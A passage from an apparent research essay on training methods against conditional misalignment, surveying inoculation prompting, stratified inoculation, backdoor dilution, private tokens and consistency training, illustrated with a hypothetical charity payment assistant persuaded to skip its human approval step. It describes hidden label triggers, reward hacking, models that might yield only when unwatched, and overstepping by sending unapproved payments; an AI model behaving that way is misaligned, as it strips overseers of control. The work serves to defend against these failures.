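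*Conditional misalignment* tested this by training GPT-4.1 on two sets of wrong answers to trivia questions, one written by GPT-4.1 itself and the other by Qwen3-32B. Both models wrote their answers under a label that asked for obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and truthful replies to everything else, and the training used the same label. The researchers first removed correct answers, refusals and answers that hinted that the errors were deliberate. They also removed every answer with a word beginning with "a", because otherwise GPT-4.1 would have had almost nothing to learn from its own text.

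Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of Qwen's weakened the label as a trigger but did not remove it. With the label restored, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The model trained on its own answers also showed no measurable misalignment under a similar harmless prompt or one with the opposite meaning.

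The paper also reports the same comparison for other models and data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when the prompt included a trigger. For trivia the trigger was the label itself, and for the teaching examples it was a similar classroom request.

| Model | Training data | Another model's replies | Its own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong trivia | 21.6 | 11.6 |
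| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Wrong trivia, longer label | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia | about 12 | about 12 |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia, longer label | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia, stricter filter | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for teaching | 8.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice for teaching | 11.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad security advice for teaching | 3.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek benefited every time, but Qwen3-32B often didn't, except when a stricter filter made the other model's answers much less like its own. Training on a model's own replies also didn't protect it without a label. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own bad security advice with no teaching request around it, 76.8% of its answers to the plain test questions were misaligned, compared with 56.3% after training on Qwen's advice.

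A further experiment replaced the two-way comparison with a five-level scale. Five models answered each trivia question, and the researchers ranked the answers from most to least probable under the model being trained. When DeepSeek trained on the most probable answers, with a mean loss of 0.53 per token (a typical probability of about 0.59), the label later triggered misalignment in 0.2% of its answers. The rate was 8.7% at the fourth level, where the mean loss was 1.60 (a typical probability of about 0.20), and fell slightly to 7.4% at the fifth. Qwen showed the same trend, with the rate rising from 2.7% at the first level to 15.8% at the fourth.

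This is a problem for the proposal, which recommends relabelling stored transcripts. These transcripts often come from an older model or a different one. Even a transcript that the current assistant wrote is usually off-policy once relabelled, because the assistant wrote it without the label. With the label, it might have given in sooner, used different words or pretended to be persuaded.

The developer could measure the loss on each surrender with the label present and keep only the transcripts where it is low. This would take little compute, but it would discard some of the useful payment work the developer kept the transcripts for. Alternatively, the developer could keep the forty turns of work, put the label before the last reply and have the assistant write a new surrender. But a developer willing to replace the ending could also replace it with one in which the assistant waits for approval.

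### Reasoning in the training data

*Conditional misalignment* also tested whether keeping a model's written reasoning in the training data weakens the trigger. Qwen3-32B reasoned and then gave wrong trivia answers under a label that described a game. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on these answers either with or without the reasoning.

With the label restored, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training with the reasoning and 6.3% after training without it. In the earlier experiment, Qwen answered without any reasoning and gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the reasoning works as an extended inoculation, because it includes an explicit statement that the user wants a wrong answer.

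The step from 6.3% to 3.1% is the cleaner comparison, because the data behind the 18.4% differed in other ways. The paper says the earlier filter removed answers longer than eight words, while the new one required at least 20. Some of the larger drop could come from that difference, or from the empty reasoning tags left in the stripped data, which the researchers mention as a possible factor.

The benefit disappeared when the two models swapped roles. After training on DeepSeek's reasoning, Qwen gave misaligned answers under the label 17.0% of the time, compared with 15–16% in the earlier experiments.

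The effect of training on a yielding transcript depends on the reasoning it contains. If the assistant writes the reasoning under the label, it will probably reason that the instruction calls for giving in. In the reasoning stored with the original relief transcript, the assistant more likely argues that approvers do make mistakes, that families are waiting, and that sending the money is therefore right. Training on that reasoning would teach the model to give in because of the argument it should resist. A developer who relabels such a transcript should remove the stored reasoning or have the assistant rewrite it under the label.

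### Production training and rewriting after the fact

Inoculation prompting has worked well in at least one realistic setting. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of cheating in reinforcement learning. According to *Conditional misalignment*, a prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced the resulting broad misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has started to use the technique in training Claude.

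*Conditional misalignment* offers several reasons why this worked better than in its own experiments. The Anthropic researchers trained their models on the models' own attempts, using the same prompt during the attempts and the training. The models also reasoned throughout. When such a model cheats, the prompt is a likely cause, so training can strengthen the link between the prompt and cheating without changing much else. The tests also left the prompt out, so the 75 to 90% figure does not show how the models would behave with it restored.

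The same work included a variant much closer to the proposal for yielding transcripts. The researchers took finished episodes, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was okay, and used supervised fine-tuning on the result. This did not prevent misalignment, which was especially noticeable when the models acted as agents.

That result is the most discouraging one for the proposal, since the relief assistant is an agent and its developer would also be adding a prompt to finished conversations. The problem may be worse than a trigger, because the rewritten episodes seem to have failed even in ordinary tests. In the Hitler and trivia experiments, labels on off-policy data usually gave good protection until somebody restored a cue. However, agentic test tasks that resemble the training tasks could themselves have supplied cues.

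The comparison has limits. A statement that hacking is okay is permission, while the labels for the relief transcript are direct requests that describe the yielding in detail. More specific labels have worked better in supervised fine-tuning. The episodes also taught a fault other than yielding.

*Conditional misalignment* also proposes that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates the trained behaviour with being misaligned. Its results fit this, since under the label, models claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time after the Hitler training, and gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time after training on insecure code and 11.6% after training on wrong trivia answers. But this ordering is weak evidence, because the first rate measures a different behaviour from the other two.

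Yielding is hard to place on this scale. An assistant that sends food money early for a kind reason does not look evil. But stories about machines that escape human control usually present them as dangerous, and a model may have learned that association. A transcript in which the assistant writes "I'll send this batch now so the families can eat" may therefore be easier to inoculate against than one in which it writes "I no longer need your approval".

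### Recontextualization

A related method also changes the prompt between writing a reply and training on it, but starts from better replies. *Conditional misalignment* describes this method, which Ariana Azarbal and colleagues call recontextualization. They have the model respond under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train it on those responses as if it had written them under one that permits misbehaviour.

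For the relief assistant, the developer would first write "Keep the approval step, whatever the user argues" in the system prompt and have a simulated user argue for dropping the step because approvers are fallible. In most replies, the assistant would probably keep the step. The developer would then replace the instruction with "You may drop the approval step if the user makes a good case" and train on the same replies. The assistant would learn to wait for approval even when its instructions allow it to go ahead without it.

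A label puts a request to yield before an example of yielding, so training on it can strengthen the connection between the two. Recontextualization instead mostly pairs permission to yield with firmness, which trains the model to behave well under the kind of prompt that might otherwise become a trigger.

One drawback of this method is that it needs new replies, so the developer can't use it on the stored transcripts. Also, if the assistant yields in the first step despite being told not to, the new prompt may not account for that reply well. Permission makes yielding less surprising, but it doesn't specify how or when to yield. The developer could filter those replies out.

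The model might also learn to ignore instructions. If the charity really does stop requiring approval for small payments, an assistant that has learned to disregard such permission might keep asking for approval. That would annoy the staff, but it would be a smaller problem than unapproved payments.

### Whether more capable models would see through the missing label

Inoculation prompting relies on the model behaving differently once the label is gone. A sceptic could argue that this works partly by luck and will fail as models improve, because the developer has repeatedly trained the model to give up the approval step. A capable model might work out that the label was a training device and that training really rewarded yielding, or it might just form a strong habit of yielding. In either case, it might keep yielding without the label, perhaps only when it expects nobody to notice.

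One argument for a label is that it makes the instructions agree with the behaviour. Training the assistant on the relief transcript under an instruction to keep the approval step would teach it to disobey, which is a worse habit. This is a good reason to label the transcript if the developer has to use it, but not a reason to keep it rather than delete it.

The amount of training also matters. A few hundred labelled transcripts would put much less pressure on a model than a long period of reinforcement learning in which yielding kept earning rewards, so the sceptic's case is stronger for that kind of reinforcement learning.

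Greater ability could also help. A more capable model may follow the label more exactly, which leaves less for training to change, and may better distinguish a requested performance from a real decision about money. But it may also recognise more situations as equivalent to the label, including ones where a user hints that the task is only an exercise.

There is little evidence on this. In the discussion under *Inoculation Prompting*, a reader proposed using a single general instruction, which would tell the model to obtain reward by any means possible. A member of the Wichers team replied that general instructions had worked less well than specific ones, probably because current models can't work out what a general instruction implies for a given dataset. The team member took this as evidence against the hope that future models could follow one general instruction throughout training and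 stay well behaved afterwards. The labels for yielding transcripts are specific, so they would avoid this problem.

According to another comment in the same discussion, inoculation becomes less effective once a model has learned to ignore the label. A more capable model might come to treat such labels as a formality.

*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple inoculation prompts that work in toy set-ups do not scale. The finding concerns the difficulty of the setting as well as the model, so it only partly supports the sceptic. Gautam and Shah found a trigger in both 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, but these are small by current standards.

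A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on the same labelled yielding transcripts and then remove the label. Each model would see the argument about approvers twice, once in what looks like a test and once in what looks like unmonitored work with a live payment tool. If the larger models yielded more often in the second case, that would support the sceptic's objection.

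## Confining the trigger with contrasting examples and private tokens

Until somebody runs such a test, a developer who labels yielding transcripts should assume that some prompts will make the model yield again. The developer can make those prompts rarer by adding conversations in which the assistant behaves well without the label, or by using a label that no user can type. Further training can also stop the label from working.

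### Clean examples under ordinary prompts

When every training example carries the same label, the data contains no good replies to prompts without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues argue that the model then has to infer where the bad behaviour should stop. Their remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, keeps the label on most of the data and pairs a small set of clean examples with other prompts.

Suppose the charity's developer has 5,000 conversations in which a user argues against the approval step, and is sure that the assistant kept the step in 250 of them. The developer leaves the label on the rest, including any doubtful cases, and gives the 250 clean conversations varied system prompts that don't ask the assistant to yield. The developer then repeats the clean conversations until they fill 1,250 of the 5,000 places in the training run, and drops 1,000 labelled conversations to make room.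 This raises the clean conversations' share from 5% to 25%.

The clean conversations get four kinds of prompt. Some are neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and some are irrelevant statements, such as a remark about how long honey keeps. Some ask for the opposite of the bad behaviour ("You keep the approval step, whatever the user argues"), and some quote the label and tell the model not to follow it. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues left out one kind at a time, the unwanted behaviour clearly increased only when they removed prompts that opposed the label. The charity's own warning against manipulation could therefore become a trigger. To guard against this, the developer can put that warning, word for word, above some of the clean conversations.

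The researchers tried the method in six set-ups, each with one trait they wanted the model to learn and one they did not. The two traits appeared together in 95% of the examples. They measured leakage as the average strength of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, under prompts that did not ask for it. The last column of the table is for models trained on a full set of clean examples.

| Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Label on everything | Stratified | Clean examples only |
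|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself | Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| French | Capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Stating its confidence | Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Historical context | Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Technical terms | Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Conditional advice | Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |
| Average | | 52.9 | 22.4 | 15.8 |

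The sycophancy set-up is the closest to yielding, because the user states an opinion and the model agrees too readily. Under a plain helpful-assistant prompt, the model scored 22.9 for sycophancy after stratified training, compared with 47.1 after ordinary inoculation and 27.8 before any training. Stratified training also led to less broad misalignment than ordinary inoculation did, for example 10.6% of answers in the medical set-up compared with 29.3%.

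In the three set-ups with harmful advice, the remaining leakage was highest under prompts worded like the label. For the label "You give reckless financial advice", one such prompt was "You give thorough financial advice". The charity's equivalent might be "Play an assistant that explains each payment clearly", so the tester should try the argument about approvers under prompts like that.

The model also usually kept more of the wanted trait. French scored 71.2 under the helpful-assistant prompt, up from 52.9 with ordinary inoculation. But when the clean examples showed neither French nor capitals, the trained model hardly ever used French without the label. The charity's clean conversations should therefore include competent payment work as well as the argument. If they only show the assistant briefly declining to skip the approval, the trained model might rarely use its payment skills without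 the label.

A developer with 250 clean conversations could also delete everything else and train on those alone. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this by repeating the clean examples for as many training steps as the stratified method used. The wanted trait reached 0.91, compared with 0.97 for stratified inoculation, on a scale where 1 is the result of training on a full set of clean examples. Leakage was lower, at 0.05 compared with 0.12, on a scale where 1 is the result of training only on mixed examples without a label. However, in the financial set-up, a filter rejected 287 of 600 replies from the model trained on repeated clean examples, mostly a sign that the repetition had damaged its writing.

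So deleting the transcripts in which the model yields is still a serious alternative. Keeping thousands of them would give the charity a modest gain in skill and more reliable text, but also somewhat more leakage.

### The cost of sorting mistakes

The case for labelling doubtful conversations is that leaving a bad one unlabelled does much more harm than labelling a clean one. Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced 5% of the clean replies under ordinary prompts with replies that showed the unwanted trait. After repetition, this changed only about 60 of 5,000 training places, but average leakage rose from 22.4 to 29.7. Leakage was 43.8 with a quarter of the clean replies replaced, and with half replaced it was 58.9, which is worse than labelling everything.

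In the other direction, they replaced half of the bad replies under the label with clean ones. That changed nearly 1,900 places, and leakage fell slightly, to 20.1.

These errors were random, but a real classifier may keep missing the same kind of case, such as a conversation in which the assistant defends the approval step and then sends the money without approval. Five repetitions under "You are a helpful assistant" would teach the model to do the same in ordinary use. The developer should check the payment records before adding any conversation to the clean group, and put the label on every conversation with an incomplete record.

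### Clean replies under the label, and passwords

Stratified training narrows the trigger, but the label still triggers the behavior. In the set-up with French and capitals, the model scored 90.6 for capitals under the exact label and 14.0 under other requests for capitals.

A developer could weaken the label by making the second kind of sorting mistake on purpose, putting the label above some clean replies so that it no longer reliably signals that yielding will follow. Dymkiewicz and colleagues call this backdoor dilution. They found that the unwanted trait under the label declined roughly in proportion to the share of bad replies left there. Leakage under other prompts stayed about the same or fell slightly on average.

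For the charity, this means changing the ending of up to half of the labelled transcripts so that the assistant waits for approval, while keeping the request to yield. If the label would otherwise make the assistant yield 80% of the time, the rate might fall to about 40%, which is still far too high for a payment system if a user can write the label or something close to it. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers also put clean replies under rewordings of the label. New requests for the unwanted trait then produced it much less often, but the exact label worked as well as before.

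A rare word used as a password can narrow the trigger further. The developer adds a clause to the label saying that it applies only when the password is present, and uses this longer label on the bad examples. Some clean examples get the same label with a wrong password or none. The model should learn that the request applies only when the right password is present. The charity can then strip the password from users' messages before the assistant reads them.

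With the correct password, the unwanted trait scored between 70 and 97 across the six set-ups. When the researchers left the password out, used a wrong one or altered the right one, the trait scored below 40 in every set-up. The highest of these scores was 39.6, for sycophancy with the password in square brackets.

The password could also work without the label. Adding it to an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt produced scores of 45.7 for sycophancy and 55.3 for dangerous medical advice. The charity would therefore have to keep the word out of everything the assistant reads, including documents and tool results. A filter would also have to catch misspellings and other variants, because Africa and Holmes found that variants of the password could bring back dangerous sports advice.

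### When clean examples strengthen the trigger

In experiments with bird names and lists of numbers, Clarke and colleagues found that clean data strengthened a hidden behaviour. They found the same effect with an inoculation prompt when they trained Qwen3-8B on 970 short tasks. In the bad examples, the reply exploited the user's scoring rule. For instance, a user who asked for a definition with a high density of technical terms got a bare list of keywords. These examples had a label stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

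When all the training examples were bad, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the label, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were bad and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. In one such answer, the model told somebody to wait and not call anyone after a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery. Under the helpful-assistant prompt the rate was 4.5%, so a test without the label would not have revealed this increase.

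This may not contradict the stratified results, even though both methods mix labelled bad examples with unlabelled clean ones, because the two groups mostly measured different things. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured leakage on the kind of task the model had trained on, without a request for the bad behaviour, while Clarke and colleagues found their increase on unrelated questions with the label present.

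The regression model that Clarke and colleagues use can produce both results. Let $b_1$ be how strongly training ties yielding to the task, here a conversation about payments in which the user argues against approval, and $b_2$ how strongly it ties yielding to the label. There are $N$ labelled examples, of which a share $t$ end in yielding, and $n_c$ clean examples of the same task without the label. Their model assumes $t = 1$. Allowing some of the labelled examples to be clean gives

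$$b_2 = \frac{t}{1 + c/N + c/(a+n_c)}, \qquad b_1 = \frac{c}{a+n_c}\,b_2,$$

where $a$ and $c$ have the same meanings and illustrative values as before. The table assumes 3,750 labelled examples, and each entry is the predicted strength of yielding, from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Same task, no label ($b_1$) | Same task, label ($b_1 + b_2$) | Other tasks, label ($b_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled yielding only | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
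| The same, plus 1,250 clean unlabelled examples | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| The same, with half the labelled replies also clean | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The clean examples lower yielding in ordinary payment conversations, as in the stratified experiments, and raise it elsewhere when the label is present, as Clarke and colleagues found. Dilution then halves the label's effect, which also fits the measurements, but the model wrongly predicts that dilution halves leakage too. The model doesn't account for the label's meaning, so 0.96 greatly overstates how much yielding a well-chosen label would allow.

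Clarke and colleagues saw both effects in a small image classifier. They put a white patch on the digits 0 to 4 and trained the network to call those images 7. Without correctly labelled, unpatched copies of those digits in the training data, the network also called 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 a 7. Adding such copies removed this error, but it also made the patch work on other digits, raising the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network called 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%.

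The kind of bad data also matters. The examples of exploited scoring rules caused little broad misalignment by themselves, so a hidden effect could emerge. When Clarke and colleagues used risky financial advice, which resembles the data in the stratified experiments, they found no case where clean data was needed to create the trigger. Training on 1,500 examples of that advice, with no label and no clean data, made 19% to 25% of the model's answers misaligned. After training with a label about a malicious assistant and 30,000 clean examples, the rate was about 3% to 5% when the test prompt omitted the label and 49% to 54% when it included the label.

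The prompts above the clean data also differed. Clarke and colleagues used a single prompt in the experiment on scoring rules. A prompt that resembled the label but didn't mention cheating raised misalignment to 9.5%. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that one neutral prompt generally protected less well than a varied set. In the poetic-style set-up, the single neutral prompt led to more leakage than putting the label on everything.

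Yielding transcripts could behave like either kind of data. They openly show the assistant giving up an approval step, so training on them should affect payment conversations whether or not the mix includes clean data. But they may contain little sign of broader hostility to oversight, such as switching off an activity log, and clean examples could tie that hostility to the label without anyone noticing. A developer who tests a model trained only on the labelled transcripts could therefore miss a trigger that appears only after training on the final mixture. The final model needs a test with the label restored, on tasks unrelated to payments.

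### Labels that users cannot type

A password is still ordinary text, which somebody might guess or find. Africa and Holmes replace the English label with a new token that the developer removes before deployment.

They first add the token to the model's vocabulary and freeze all the other weights. They then train the token's two vectors, one for reading it and one for writing it, on about a thousand pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but only one shows the unwanted trait. In the exercises, the model has to identify the answer with the trait, for example, or name the trait with the new token. For the charity, each pair could be the relief conversation with two endings, one in which the assistant sends the money and one in which it waits.

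Once the token has a meaning, the developer uses it as the whole system prompt for the bad examples. The other half of the training data is clean examples with varied ordinary prompts. Before deployment, the developer deletes the token's vectors. The model splits user text into ordinary tokens, so no typed message can produce the deleted one.

Africa and Holmes compared this with stratified inoculation on three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, using harmful advice and odd tastes in art as the bad data. In the informative comparisons, typing the English label produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified training, and at most 8% of the time after training with the private token. On sports and financial advice, the most effective of 21 typed prompts made answers hardly more dangerous than the untrained model's, but on medical advice some prompts brought back part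 of the behaviour.

The token has to acquire its own meaning first. When the researchers skipped that step in a control experiment, the token kept the vectors of the ordinary word "thing", and a typed look-alike could then bring back the dangerous advice.

However, the method failed on sycophancy, the tested behaviour most like yielding. On greatest common divisor problems, the Qwen model trained with the private token agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time without any label. That was barely better than the 29.8% with no inoculation and worse than the 17.7% with stratified inoculation. When a typed prompt asked for agreement, the rate was 61.5%.

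Even before training, Qwen agreed with wrong answers 51% of the time when asked to. A private token can keep training from creating a new typed trigger, but it can't stop a model from following a request it already obeys. The charity may have the same problem, because a role-play label works in training only if the assistant is already fairly willing to play along, and that willingness would remain after the developer deleted the token.

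The bad behaviour also stays in the model's weights. Africa and Holmes gave an attacker access to those weights and used an automated search to find a system prompt that would bring the behaviour back. On Gemma, the search worked nearly as well as it did after stratified training with an English label. It worked about half as well on OLMo and did not work on Qwen. This matters most if the charity runs a model whose weights anyone can download.

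*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* instead gives a new token its meaning through midtraining, a stage between a model's general training on text and its training as an assistant. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode and well everywhere else. They later fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode.

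Without that prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but never trained on the documents. Documents about deception or misuse also reduced how much the model learned from the risky advice. So the charity might not need documents about approval steps, and could instead write about AI systems that escape control in a marked setting.

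But an ordinary English label worked better against risky advice and about as well against broader misalignment, at a much lower cost. The results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. Tests of the quarantine token also showed that English prompts similar to those used in training could still bring the bad behaviour back, possibly because the documents and prompts explained the mode in ordinary words, which themselves became cues. Africa and Holmes used their token alone, and trained on clean replies to prompts that opposed the label.

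Inoculation adapters, the extra weights that the developer removes after training, leave no label for a user to type. Riché and colleagues reported fewer surprising triggers with this method. When Africa and Holmes tried it on sports advice, it lowered misalignment under the English label in two of three models, but the models no longer learned the wanted trait of giving historical background.

### Training the normal answer back in

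Once the label has become a trigger, another remedy is to train the model to ignore it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) start with a model already trained on labelled bad examples. They ask it questions without the label and save its answers. They then put the label in front of the same questions and train the model to give the saved answers.

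If $x$ is a prompt, $s$ the label and $\hat{y}$ the model's own reply to $x$ alone, the further training lowers

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid s, x).$$

The developer would have a simulated user argue with the relief assistant in the ordinary way and save the replies in which the assistant waits for approval. The developer would then put the request to yield back and train on those replies. Every labelled example in this round shows good behaviour, whereas dilution leaves many bad examples in the data.

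Gautam and colleagues tested the method on the same three Llama and Qwen models in which Gautam and Shah had found a trigger, after fine-tuning them on narrow harmful data with a label. When the label was restored, misalignment fell to near zero on average. It also fell with paraphrases of the label and with less direct cues, and it stayed near zero without a label. No other method covered here had better results for a trigger that users can type. But the test used only eight questions with five answers each, and none of the questions involved a long argument or a working tool.

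The method copies whatever the model does without the label. If the assistant gives in to one persistent user in five, a fifth of the saved replies will show it giving in, and the developer will train that behavior back into the model. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier findings that consistency training can reinforce misalignment a model already has. The developer therefore has to check the saved replies, including the payments, and throw out the bad ones.

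As with recontextualization, the assistant might learn to ignore requests that it should follow. The further training should therefore include real cancellations of the approval step and requests for fiction, with replies in which the assistant does what the person asked.

This remedy works only if the assistant gives good replies without the label. If it often yields to ordinary users, discarding the bad replies could leave mainly easy conversations. The developer would then need another source of good replies to harder arguments.

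## Training models to answer arguments against oversight

Refutation training is one way to teach models to answer arguments against oversight. The evidence for it comes from quiz questions, staged dilemmas and moral advice, none of which involves a long argument about human oversight.

### Threat and refutation as training data

Komissarov describes two parts of attitudinal inoculation in people. One is threat, the recognition that a belief is open to attack. The other is refutation in advance, working out answers before the attack comes.

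Refutation is easy to turn into training data because it can be written as the assistant's reply, which the model learns to give after the user's argument. Threat is harder to reproduce in training. The closest equivalent is to choose examples the model would have got wrong, since those change it most.

In the earlier example with a single choice, training pushes the logit of a reply by one minus the reply's probability. If the assistant already waits for approval 98% of the time after a weak argument, the push toward waiting is only 0.02. After an argument that makes it send the money 80% of the time, the push is 0.80, forty times as strong. The developer should therefore look for arguments that persuade the current assistant. Yielding transcripts contain many of them, and the developer can keep the user's side of each transcript and write a new ending.

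McGuire weakened his arguments so they would not overturn the belief they were meant to protect. A trainer has less need to do this because the trainer decides how the transcript ends.

No developer can foresee every argument. Komissarov cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains in which people's resistance extended to arguments that their inoculation had not covered. In the experiment described earlier, however, McGuire's refutational defence gave almost no such protection. The charity's developer could test whether the assistant's resistance extends to new arguments by leaving some types of argument out of training. The assistant might train on arguments about fallible approvers and slow payments, then be tested on the argument that the approval step insults local staff.

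### Keeping the step with and without a rebuttal

In one rewritten ending, the relief assistant answers the user's argument:

> "You're right that approvers miss things and that waiting hurts people. But an approver still catches some of my mistakes, and nobody will if I skip the check. I've marked this batch as urgent and I'm waiting for approval."

In another, it has no answer:

> "I can't fault your argument, and the approval step may be doing more harm than good tonight. But dropping it is the charity's decision. I'll keep waiting, and I've sent your argument to the staff member on duty."

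In both cases, the assistant leaves the money where it is. The two may differ when the user returns with a stronger argument, for example that the approver has not caught an error in the last two hundred batches. If every training transcript shows the assistant winning the argument and then waiting for approval, the model may learn to wait because it won, and a user who wins the argument could then persuade it to act without approval.

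Suppose the assistant can rebut 95% of the arguments it meets and gives up the approval step whenever it can't. The probability that it keeps the step through 20 independent arguments is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Now suppose it also keeps the step in 90% of the cases where it has no rebuttal. Its chance of yielding to any one argument falls from 5% to 0.5%, and its chance of keeping the step through all 20 rises to about 90%. Real arguments are not independent, since a persistent user learns from each reply, but that probably makes it more valuable for the assistant to keep the step when it has no rebuttal.

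Sometimes the user is right about tonight, so a model that always has to produce a rebuttal would also learn to invent one, which is dishonest. The charity would then never hear a true complaint about its approvals, and its staff would have less reason to take the assistant's other objections seriously.

The specification in *SIGMA* allows a model to admit that it cannot immediately counter an argument and still refuse to undermine oversight. A version written as a list of rules adds that the model should, if possible, pass the argument to the people responsible for the model. Under the specification, the model should also treat a persuasive case for undermining oversight as grounds for suspicion.

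That last request is reasonable if the suspicion stays in proportion. Imagine that 1% of the users who argue about approvals are trying to manipulate the assistant, and that 80% of them bring a polished argument, compared with 10% of sincere users. After a polished argument, the probability of manipulation is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 0.075.$$

The chance that someone making a good argument is insincere has risen more than sevenfold, but over 90% of these people are still sincere. The assistant therefore has reason to check more carefully, but not to accuse anyone.

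The assistant can change its mind about the approval step and still follow it. Under the rule-based specification, a user who explains why an action would be good has not thereby authorized it. One could object that a commitment no argument can change is dogmatic and would protect a bad rule as firmly as a good one. But if the argument against the step is sound, the charity can drop the step, and the assistant can help by forwarding the argument.

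### Training on arguments that worked

Huang and colleagues, who measured how easily models abandon correct answers to yes/no questions, also tried to reduce this tendency through training. They collected 9,497 cases in which a model had answered correctly and then changed its answer within four persuasive turns. For each of their six models, they used 400 cases for training and 100 for testing. They trained the models to identify the persuasive tactic and keep the correct answer.

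The table gives the percentage of cases in which persuasion failed. The middle column is for untrained models whose system prompt included the instruction to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments".

| Model | No defence | Instruction only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
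| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Training made GPT-4o-mini almost impossible to persuade and more than doubled Mistral's resistance. It had almost no effect on the two Llama models, even though they had trained on their own failures. Huang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including differences in earlier alignment training and the small number of examples. The comparison is also uneven, because they trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the other models with a method that updates only a small set of added weights.

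More surprisingly, the instruction accounted for most of the improvement in Mistral and outperformed fine-tuning in both Llama models. Before paying for refutation training, the charity's developer should compare it with adding one line to the system prompt.

The gains could also depend on the format of the question. When the researchers asked for a confidence score with every answer, the fine-tuned Mistral resisted only 51.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for Mistral given the instruction without fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini stayed at 98.7%.

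Spotting a tactic is a poor way to handle the relief conversation. If an aid worker says that families are hungry and the assistant replies that this is an emotional appeal, it insults a sincere person and doesn't answer the argument. Every case in the test also began with a correct answer, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored 100%. GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% might therefore reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

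### Resisting bad arguments while accepting corrections

A test called DuET-PD can distinguish these two. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built it from 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 on professional knowledge and 946 on safety. (This is not the Tan group that studied inoculation prompting.) After the model answers a question, three turns of persuasion push it toward a wrong answer if it was right, or toward the right answer if it was wrong.

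The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred replies, which refuted misleading arguments and accepted corrective ones. Each turn of persuasion gave two training pairs. In the first, the new conversational reply was preferred over Llama's original. In the second, the preferred reply was the right answer to the question that followed.

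This design suits the relief assistant. One pair would cover what the assistant tells the user, and the other would cover whether it calls the payment tool. Training would therefore also correct an assistant that politely disagrees with the user but still makes the payment.

One version of the training data contained only misleading persuasion, and another contained both kinds. The table's fourth column is a percentage of all questions, and its last column is a percentage of the questions the model got wrong at first.

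| Questions | Defence | Right at the start | Still right after misleading arguments | Corrected after valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | None | 72.03 | 4.21 | 71.65 |
| Safety | Instruction to be cautious | 72.03 | 13.65 | 87.34 |
| Safety | Trained on misleading arguments only | 90.04 | 89.44 | 1.22 |
| Safety | Trained on both kinds | 88.98 | 76.54 | 70.33 |
| Knowledge | None | 37.38 | 1.25 | 98.74 |
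| Knowledge | Trained on misleading arguments only | 36.46 | 34.07 | 14.35 |
| Knowledge | Trained on both kinds | 37.54 | 9.93 | 89.44 |

Training on both kinds of data raised accuracy under misleading safety arguments from 4.21% to 76.54%. Part of that rise came from more accurate initial answers. If only the rate of giving in had changed, accuracy under these arguments would have been about 62%, so most of the improvement came from giving in less often.

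Tan, Chin and colleagues found that a Llama model did respond to training, unlike the two that Huang and colleagues tried. They used a different method and probably had far more data, because they drew six training pairs from each three-turn dialogue, across half of their questions and seven kinds of persuasion. Huang and colleagues' poor result with 400 examples may therefore be weak evidence of what Llama models can learn.

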